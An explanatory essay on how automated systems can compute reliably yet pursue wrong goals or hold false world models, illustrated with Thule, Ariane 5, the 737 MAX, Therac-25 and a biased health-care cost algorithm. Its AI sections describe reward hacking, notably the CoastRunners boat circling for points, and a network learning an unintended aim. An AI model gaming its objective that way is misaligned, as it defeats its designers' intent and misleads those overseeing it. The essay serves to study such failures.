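# Reliable Computation and Correct Objectives: Why Automated Systems Can Run Perfectly and Still Be Wrong

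## What is the difference between computing reliably and being right?

An automated system processes information and either acts on the result or passes it to someone who will. People often judge such a system by its reliability, meaning how faithfully it carries out its program from one run to the next. A reliable system can still cause harm if its builders gave it the wrong goal or if its model of the world is false. Safety engineers, software engineers and AI researchers have all encountered this problem and describe it in different terms. A false missile alarm from 1960 is a good first example because the equipment that raised it seems to have been working properly.

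### The moon over Thule

The United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to get about 15 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile attack. The first of its three radar sites, at Thule, Greenland, came into service on 30 September 1960, according to *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Department of Defense. On 5 October the moon rose into one of the site's radar beams. The system classed the echoes as a possible missile threat and automatically sent warnings to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado.

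A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse, timing the echo, and multiplying half that time by the speed of light (d = ct/2). *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000) gives the required range of BMEWS as 4,800 kilometres, and an echo from that distance takes about 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon, 384,400 kilometres away, takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the transmitter has sent many more pulses, and if the equipment pairs the echo with a recent one, the moon appears to be only a few thousand kilometres away. This fits Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, which reports that the echoes looked on the screens exactly like those of much nearer missiles.

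Accounts of how people spotted the mistake differ. Stone and Banner credit an Air Force captain at the site, who switched off the transmitter in the sector that was raising the alarms, saw the echoes stop, and inferred that they came from the moon. Time credits Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who ran the project, who was at home when he heard the signals described over the telephone. In *The Limits of Correctness*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) credits common sense at a hurried conference, given that the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader was in New York. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) gives the warning's stated certainty as 99.9 per cent and reports that some accounts describe calm checking and others near panic. Stone and Banner also give a different date, 6 September, which was before the site was in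 service. In the most sober account, Wainstein and colleagues report that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false.

### Three kinds of error

The alarm came from the false assumption that a strong echo from above the northern horizon must come from something within range. This is a world-model error, a gap between the assumptions a system uses to interpret its inputs and the situation it is in. In none of these accounts did a broken part cause the alarm. Smith does mention that an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable, but the break defeated an early attempt to override the alarm rather than causing it. In Time's version, the radars met every specification and on this occasion worked too well. A world-model error can occur even when the relevant facts are known. US Army engineers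 had bounced radar signals off the moon as early as 1946, and Lincoln Laboratory, which helped design BMEWS, did pioneering work on lunar radar with the same installation that served as the model for the BMEWS trackers, but the warning system did not incorporate this knowledge.

Twenty years later a different kind of fault set off the same warning network. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a failed 46-cent chip put stray 2s into routine messages that should have shown 000 missiles. The messages showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines, although the warning sensors showed nothing unusual. An execution error like this one occurs when a system does not compute what its program prescribes, for example because of a hardware fault or a coding mistake. Computational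 reliability is the degree to which a system is free of such errors over time and across runs. The false alarm was not purely an execution error, however, since the Pentagon also blamed the design of the messages.

An objective error is a gap between what the system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. Thule provides no clear example, but it would have if the Air Force had judged the station only on never missing a missile. The best station by that standard would have raised the alarm at everything that moved, even with sound hardware and an accurate picture of the sky. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* summarises an actual Air Force requirement of November 1957, which set 100 per cent reliability as an aim and also called for the rejection of false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

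The repair that stopped the Thule radar from mistaking the moon for missiles also made the station look slightly worse by its own measure of equipment health. A Lincoln Laboratory team went there in December 1960, and one member saw that the radar could change frequency about every two seconds. The lunar echo takes longer than that to return, so it would arrive on a frequency the receiver had already left. In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former technician, recalls that the frequency changes left the receivers slightly out of tune, so indicator lights in the control rooms routinely turned yellow, the colour for a marginal component.

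### Where the errors enter a control loop

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) uses ideas from control theory to analyse accidents. A controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of it. A household thermostat's goal is the set temperature, and its model holds little more than the current temperature and perhaps a rule about what heating does. When the temperature in the model is below the set temperature, the thermostat switches on the heater. A sensor measures the result and updates the model, and the thermostat switches the heater off once the room reaches the set temperature. Air traffic control needs the same loop with a much larger model.

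An objective error is a mistake in the goal. If the owner leaves the thermostat set to 22 degrees in an empty house, it keeps the house at 22 degrees. A world-model error is a mistake in the system's model of the world, and it often comes from the feedback. If the installer has put the sensor in direct sun, it correctly measures the temperature of that patch of wall, but the room is colder, so the heater stays off while the occupants are cold. Execution errors can occur wherever something has to carry out an instruction. For example, a program may test for "greater than" where its author meant "less than", or a heater may never receive the command.

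Leveson holds that accidents, particularly those caused by interactions between components, most often result from a mismatch between the controller's model of the process and the process's actual state. The mismatch can exist from the start, develop later as feedback goes missing or becomes less accurate, or occur briefly because measurements take time to arrive. The controller may then issue an unsafe command, fail to issue a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop at the wrong time.

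Developers also have models, including models of their own working practices. A Titan/Centaur rocket carrying a Milstar satellite failed because of a typing error on a tape of data for the attitude-control software. Each group on the project wrongly believed that another was testing the software with the real tape. The typing error became a world-model error once it gave the software a false description of the rocket, because the software could then follow its instructions exactly and still steer wrongly.

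A part can also break because of an error elsewhere in the system. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft brakes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The error was in the simulator's feedback, so stronger pedals would not have corrected it.

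### Verification and validation

Software engineers make a related distinction between verification and validation. Verifying a system means checking that it meets its specification, which states what the system should do, in words, code or a reward function. Validating it means checking that the specification is the right one. In a 1984 article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, the software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

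Verification is well suited to catching execution errors. It cannot expose a wrong goal, because the goal is part of the standard it checks the system against, and it catches a false assumption only if someone has written the true facts into the specification. Smith's argument about proofs of program correctness starts from the same limit. At Thule, some of the validation happened by accident. According to Ray's chronology, the equipment was still awaiting final calibration and a round of tests in October 1960; the site became manually operable on 31 December and automatically operable on 30 January 1961, ten days after NORAD's commander heard the proposal to shift frequencies. The moonrise could therefore count as a useful field test, though the site was already sending its warnings to Colorado.

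### What changes with a trained neural network

A thermostat's designer can point to the set temperature and to the line of code that compares it with the reading. A neural network has no such line. It is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts step by step so that the outputs score better on some measure, such as how well they predict the next word of a text. Engineers write the measure and the procedure, but not the weights. Nobody writes down the goal the finished network will pursue in a new situation or the assumptions it will use to interpret that situation, so researchers have to infer both from its behaviour or its weights.

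An execution error still means that the machine computed incorrectly, in this case that the chips did not multiply and add as the weights prescribe. A network can perform billions of these operations correctly and still give a wrong answer. Objective errors can now arise in two ways. The training measure may be a poor stand-in for what its designers wanted, which allows reward hacking, where a system scores well by means that defeat the measure's purpose. Or the measure may be sound, but the network may have learned some other aim that scored equally well in training. World-model errors become harder to see in advance, because there is no list of assumptions in which a reviewer could notice that the moon is missing. Engineers can still verify the arithmetic, but they have only test cases and written guidelines for the behaviour, not a complete specification.

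A language model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. It gives a score, z, to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random. In the standard scheme, the probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j. The number T, the "temperature", controls how often the model picks a token other than the top-scoring one. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Someone who asks ten times will get the less likely answer about three times, and all ten runs may have executed perfectly. Such inconsistency, meaning different outcomes when the same system repeats the same task, is not by itself evidence of an execution error.

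Consistency is also weak evidence that an answer is right. As the temperature T approaches zero, the model gives its more probable answer nearly every time. If that answer is false, a user who got the true answer three times in ten at a higher temperature now almost never gets it.

### Wiener and Yudkowsky

In May 1960, five months before the Thule alarm, *Science* published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interrupt once it has begun, they had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning depends largely on people being unable to intervene. At Thule, a false picture of the world did little damage because a captain could switch off a transmitter and officers in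 Colorado could disbelieve a screen.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) divides failures into two kinds. In a technical failure, people build an AI that does not work the way they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they try to build the wrong thing, so nobody would benefit even if they succeeded. A philosophical failure is roughly an objective error in the builders' own intentions, but technical failures include much more than execution errors. Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with an old, probably apocryphal story about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. Their photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The network presumably computed correctly, but the researchers misunderstood what it had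 learned. Yudkowsky called the two categories fuzzy and said a project could fail in both ways at once.

### Borderline cases

The three-way division is also fuzzy, especially where a requirement is missing. The Air Force's 1957 requirement listed meteors and atmospheric phenomena as sources of false alarms but, according to Ray's summary, did not list the moon. The alarm can be classed as either a world-model error or an objective error, depending on what counts as the specification. If the specification is the general purpose of warning about missiles and nothing else, the goal was right, but the designers' model of the sky was missing an object. If it is the written list, the objective was wrong, because the Air Force wanted a station that ignored everything except missiles and asked for one that ignored a shorter list of things.

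The loss of the Mars Polar Lander has the same ambiguity. As Leveson and Thomas describe it, the landing-leg sensors could be expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

Smith also asks whose intention counts. The people want peace, the president takes that to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and further down the chain a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on a particular wire. The program can do exactly what the technician intended and still not be what the people wanted.

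Sometimes there is never enough evidence to classify a failure. McManus recalls that the angles and speeds of the lunar echoes did not fit the programmed pattern of a threat, and that there were so many echoes that they overloaded the computers. If so, the program's model did exclude the moon, and limited capacity was at least partly to blame. The absence of predicted impact points is some evidence for this. But McManus also says that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain bunker closed during the alarm, when planners did not expect a hardened command centre before about 1963, so the memoir should be treated with caution. The cause of the false alarm of 9 November 1979 is even less clear. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a test somehow fed the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later conceded that the precise failure could not be replicated.

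Leveson would object to looking for a single label. On this view, an accident has no root cause, only a set of controls that failed to enforce a safety constraint. The investigation of one friendly-fire shootdown in 1994 identified 130 factors. This is a good objection to looking for a culprit, but it is weaker when the task is to choose a repair, because a new 46-cent chip would not have prevented the false alarm caused by the moon, and shifting the radar's frequency would not have fixed the chip.

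## How can a system cause an accident when no part of it has failed?

A system can do something dangerous even when every component meets its specification. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson describes one type of aircraft on which, the US aviation regulator warned, the stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving. Each component worked as specified, and the delay came from how they interacted. Leveson calls accidents caused by such interactions system accidents, and argues that making each component more reliable does little to prevent them.

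Investigators have reconstructed several accidents of roughly this kind almost second by second. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, sensors gave false readings, but the software that acted on them did what its designers had specified.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Apart from worn tyres, the aircraft was in working order, according to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

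An A320 slows down on a runway using spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings, destroying the remaining lift and pressing the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 during its climb, and all 223 people aboard died. To prevent deployment in flight, the A320's computers kept both devices locked until the sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers unlocked only when the shock absorber on each main landing gear leg carried a load of at least 6,300 kilograms or the wheel speed on both legs was above 72 knots. The reversers unlocked only when both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override the lock.

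Earlier flights had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as the airline's manual allowed. The pilot also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. By then a weather front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft had a strong tailwind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers stayed locked until then, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more to start working.

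The designers had assumed that an aircraft that has landed will rest firmly on both legs, or at least spin the wheels on both. This one was on the runway but leaning on one leg, and it was moving so fast that the wings still carried much of its weight. The computers did what the specification required for an aircraft in flight. The delay probably mattered a great deal, because the aircraft covered 755 metres during those nine seconds, and the commission estimated that it would have needed only about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop.

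The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause and the braking logic as a contributing factor. The tailwind was well above the 10-knot limit, the cockpit displays showed it, and the crew still had time to abandon the landing. Leveson thinks investigators in those years blamed A320 pilots too readily and that the design of the automation was mainly at fault. Both views of the Warsaw accident have a good case. A slower landing would have met the logic's conditions for braking, but the logic also withheld the brakes in the kind of landing that most needed them. The commission itself recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

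### Ariane 5, 1996

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of a fault in software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the problem began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement and sends the results to the main computer.

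Before launch, this unit aligns itself on the assumption that the rocket is standing still. On Ariane 4, the engineers let the alignment program keep running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that, if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this option once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would use the same software.

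The alignment program calculates a quantity called horizontal bias, which grows with the rocket's horizontal speed, and converts it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest value such an integer can hold is 32,767. A larger value makes the processor raise an exception, a signal that it cannot complete an instruction. The engineers had identified seven variables that carried this risk and protected four of them. They left horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent and believed these values could never grow too large. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

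The conversion failed about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing a record of it and shutting down its processor. The unit did all of this. The main computer then read the diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

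The project's partners jointly and deliberately left out the protection because of a false belief about the flight, so the omission was a world-model error rather than a coding slip. Ordinary testing against the specification could not have exposed it, because the partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. In simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real units with a software model. The board concluded that a ground test with realistic flight data would have revealed the fault.

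### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushes the nose of a 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the pilots are flying manually with the flaps up and the angle at which the wing meets the air (the angle of attack) is high. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, Boeing added MCAS because larger engines had changed the aircraft's handling near a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel enough like earlier 737s that pilots of those aircraft would need no simulator training.

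The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but on any one flight MCAS used only one. On 28 October 2018 engineers fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that was off by about 21 degrees, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The next morning, after the crew of Flight 610 retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released them. It did so repeatedly until the aircraft hit the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, as the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* confirms. On 10 March 2019 a false reading of 74.5 degrees preceded the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The two accidents killed 346 people.

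MCAS responded as specified to a high angle-of-attack reading, but the true angle was not high. Boeing had also wrongly assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted movement within three seconds and then trim the aircraft fully back to balance. Because of this assumption, its engineers rated an unwanted activation as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", so MCAS did not undergo the formal failure analyses that might have exposed its dependence on one sensor. In the simulator, they tested unwanted movements of 0.6 degrees, although the final design allowed 2.5 degrees at low speed, and they did not simulate a false sensor reading. They discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one.

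Real crews behaved differently. The same aircraft had the same trouble the evening before the accident, and its crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was happening. They then cut the power to the stabiliser motor and flew on to Jakarta. The accident crew never cut the power, and by the end one pilot was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports that Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in the simulator. The design still met every certification requirement, and Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, objected that people had died even though it was compliant.

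The MAX did have one plain implementation error. Boeing required an alert on every aircraft when the two sensors disagreed, but the software it received showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional display. About 20 per cent of airlines had bought it, but Lion Air had not. KNKT listed the missing alert among nine contributing factors because the alert could have led mechanics to the bad sensor after the earlier flight.

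The US regulator, the FAA (2020), required several changes before the MAX could fly again. MCAS now uses both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. These changes mostly alter what the software does rather than make it more reliable.

### Why a backup can fail too

Engineers usually protect a critical system with redundancy, meaning spare units that take over or outvote a faulty one. This works well when units fail independently. If three units each give a wrong result with probability p = 1/1,000, and the system follows the majority, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three units at once, those shared failures alone occur once in 10,000 uses, more than thirty times as often as the majority would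 be wrong if the units failed independently. Engineers call these common-mode failures, and adding a fourth or fifth identical unit does not reduce them.

Wear and manufacturing defects tend to affect one unit at a time, while a design fault is present in every copy from the beginning. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes the same distinction: duplicating hardware helps because worn parts fail independently, but duplicating software does not necessarily help.

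Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. Both were healthy, but the backup shut down, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the rule that shut them down to the programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to switch off a faulty unit and let a healthy one take over.

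The 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because its second sensor was working but MCAS did not use it. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but a disagreement is reason enough to keep MCAS off, because a pilot can fly without it. A rocket needs attitude data to fly, so the board recommended that the units supplying it keep sending their best estimate instead of shutting down.

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down both a primary system and its backup at NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris across British airspace, contained two waypoints with the same code, DVL. One was at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. When the software extracted the British part of the route, it matched the exit from British airspace to the waypoint in North Dakota,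 which comes before the entry point on the route, so no valid British section existed. The program raised a critical exception and stopped, as its designers intended, to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and stopped in the same way. NATS wrote in its preliminary report of September 2023 that all this took less than 20 seconds, and that the system had already processed more than 15 million flight plans. Staff had to enter plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

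### Writing the program several times

Identical copies of a program share its faults, so separate teams could instead write different programs from the same specification. Engineers call this N-version programming. The programs run side by side and the system uses the majority result, in the hope that independent authors will make different mistakes.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 9 students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million test cases and compared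 the answers with those of a reference program.

The programs were good individually, and 23 of them were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened in only about 126 cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, examined the faults to find out why different programs failed on the same inputs. Sometimes several programmers had made the same mistake in a difficult part of the problem. More surprisingly, some unrelated mistakes in different parts of the programs caused failures on the same unusual inputs. They concluded that small differences in how the teams worked would do little to reduce these shared failures.

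Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. People sometimes overstate the result, which comes from student programmers working on one small problem. It refutes the assumption that versions fail independently. A majority of three can still be more reliable than a single program, though by less than the formula above predicts. But voting offers no protection against a wrong specification, because all the versions follow the same one. Three programs that correctly implemented the Warsaw braking rules would all have kept the spoilers locked.

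Cost used to keep N-version programming rare outside safety-critical work. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment with it again.

### Do flawed requirements cause nearly all software accidents?

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson writes that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that of the hundreds studied over 40 years, "none have involved erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements". Leveson's earlier paper on cars explains that requirements may prescribe unsafe behaviour, leave out something needed for safety, or fail to rule out extra behaviour that nobody asked for. One military aircraft's software kept its load balanced by releasing bombs and empty fuel tanks evenly from both sides. It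 did so even when the aircraft was upside down, so the released object fell onto the wing, dented it and rolled off. An F-16's computer obeyed a test pilot's command to raise the landing gear while the aircraft was standing on the runway.

In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory examined 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Few were simple coding errors inside a single module. Failure to recognise or understand the requirements caused 62 per cent of the safety-related errors in what the software did on Voyager, and 79 per cent on Galileo. Safety-related errors in the connection between the software and the rest of the spacecraft most often came from misunderstanding how the hardware worked.

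These figures support Leveson, but less strongly than they seem to. Lutz counted errors found during integration and system testing, after programmers had tested their modules individually and removed many of their coding mistakes. The counts are therefore better evidence of which errors survive early testing than of which errors programmers make. Engineers also found these errors on the ground, before they could cause accidents.

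### When execution does fail

Several well-documented cases are harder to reconcile with the claim. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was on duty but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, attributes this to the way the system calculated time. The system counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary arithmetic cannot represent 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot represent one third, and the computer's 24-bit registers stored a value slightly too small. The clock therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. After about 100 hours of running, or 3.6 million ticks, it was about 0.34 seconds slow. As a result, the software looked for the Scud 687 metres from the correct position,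 by the agency's figures, found nothing there and dropped the target.

This was partly an execution error, because the program miscalculated elapsed time. But the error did little harm over a few hours, and the designers had not expected anyone to run a battery for days. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The Army warned other units against "very long" running times without saying how long that was, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

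The Therac-25 is a harder case for Leveson, who helped to investigate it. This radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. It could treat with a weak electron beam or produce X-rays by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Leveson and Turner described two of its software faults in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, one part of the program could miss the change. The machine could then fire the strong beam with no target in the way. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The other fault was in a one-byte counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine. The program skipped a position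 check whenever the counter was zero, so an operator who pressed a key at that moment could start the beam with the equipment in the wrong place.

Both behaviours were programming errors that nobody had specified. Leveson could reply that the requirements were still unsafe, because they allowed a single software error to cause a lethal dose. The older Therac-20 is good evidence for this. It had the same editing fault, but its hardware interlocks prevented overdoses, and the manufacturer left those interlocks out of the new model. But by this reasoning almost any fatal coding error would count as a requirements flaw, because better requirements could always have demanded another safeguard. The claim is therefore more useful as advice about where to put safeguards than as a statistic about what causes accidents.

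A processor running correct software can also produce wrong results without any sign of an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes one such case at Facebook. Files were disappearing from a database, and engineers traced the loss to one core of one processor. The core returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, although it got the 52nd power right. The program used such results to work out file sizes and skipped any file whose size came out as zero.

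In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google estimated that a few such cores turn up in every several thousand machines. One of theirs made a consistent encryption error that it reversed when decrypting. A file encrypted and decrypted on that core came back intact, so the obvious check passed, but decrypting the file on any other machine produced gibberish.

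## What happens when a system pursues the wrong measure precisely?

A computer can only optimise something it can calculate, and what people want from it, such as good medical care or a helpful answer, can rarely be measured directly. Developers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity they expect to rise and fall with what they want. For a hospital, the proxy might be the cost of a patient's treatment, and for a chatbot, the number of users who press a thumbs-up button.

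A proxy usually works well in the cases its designers had in mind, but an optimiser compares options by the proxy alone. Suppose it has 1,000 options. The score matches the real value for 999 of them, but the last one has the highest score and no value. A search that tries ten options at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the bad one, while a search that tries all 1,000 will always choose it, without any mistake in the calculation.

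### The boat race of 2016

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim well enough.

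The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

DeepMind (2020) explains the episode as a problem with reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". In that case, the designer gives every state of the game a number Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent by Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) for each move. Ignoring any discount for delay, the rewards for a series of moves add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a boat that circles back to where it began gets a total of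 zero for the lap. In CoastRunners the targets reappeared, so the boat was rewarded again on every lap.

This repair works only if the designer can write down what counts as progress, which is easy for a race but much harder for a conversation. OpenAI's researchers suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback instead, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But feedback is also a proxy, and nine years later it caused trouble for OpenAI in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

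### Predicting cost and ranking need

A proxy can do harm even while the system's behaviour looks entirely normal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. Outsiders can seldom inspect such tools, but these researchers had the program's inputs, scores and objective, as well as the patients' later records.

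The data, from a large academic hospital, covered about 100,000 patient-years from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending for the coming year. The hospital used this prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the scheme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

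The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. The researchers checked its calibration by comparing Black and White patients with the same score, and found that their average costs the following year were roughly equal. At the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

When the outcome measured was health, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Judging by earlier studies, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone would imply a difference of about 30 per cent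 in mortality.

This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

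A simplified linear model shows why accuracy did not help. In it, each chronic condition adds b dollars to a patient's costs, and a Black patient's care costs d dollars less than that of an equally ill White patient. A perfect predictor of cost then gives a White patient with H conditions the same score as a Black patient with H + d/b conditions. More data would not shrink this gap of d/b conditions, because the difference is in actual spending. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

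To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

### Changing the target

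The researchers then built three new predictors, training each in the same way on a random two-thirds of the patients and testing it on the rest. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions predictor was somewhat less accurate at identifying costly patients. The group it selected later accounted for 12.1 per cent of all spending, compared with 16.5 per cent for the group selected by predicted total cost.

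Doctors had the final say over enrolment, but they corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the scheme, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but by their own statistical test (P = 0.83) the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9 per cent.

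Cost was the wrong target for an algorithm whose stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. The manufacturer's choice still seemed reasonable, because care management is partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used algorithms. Cost would have been the right target for a health system that only wanted to find its most expensive patients.

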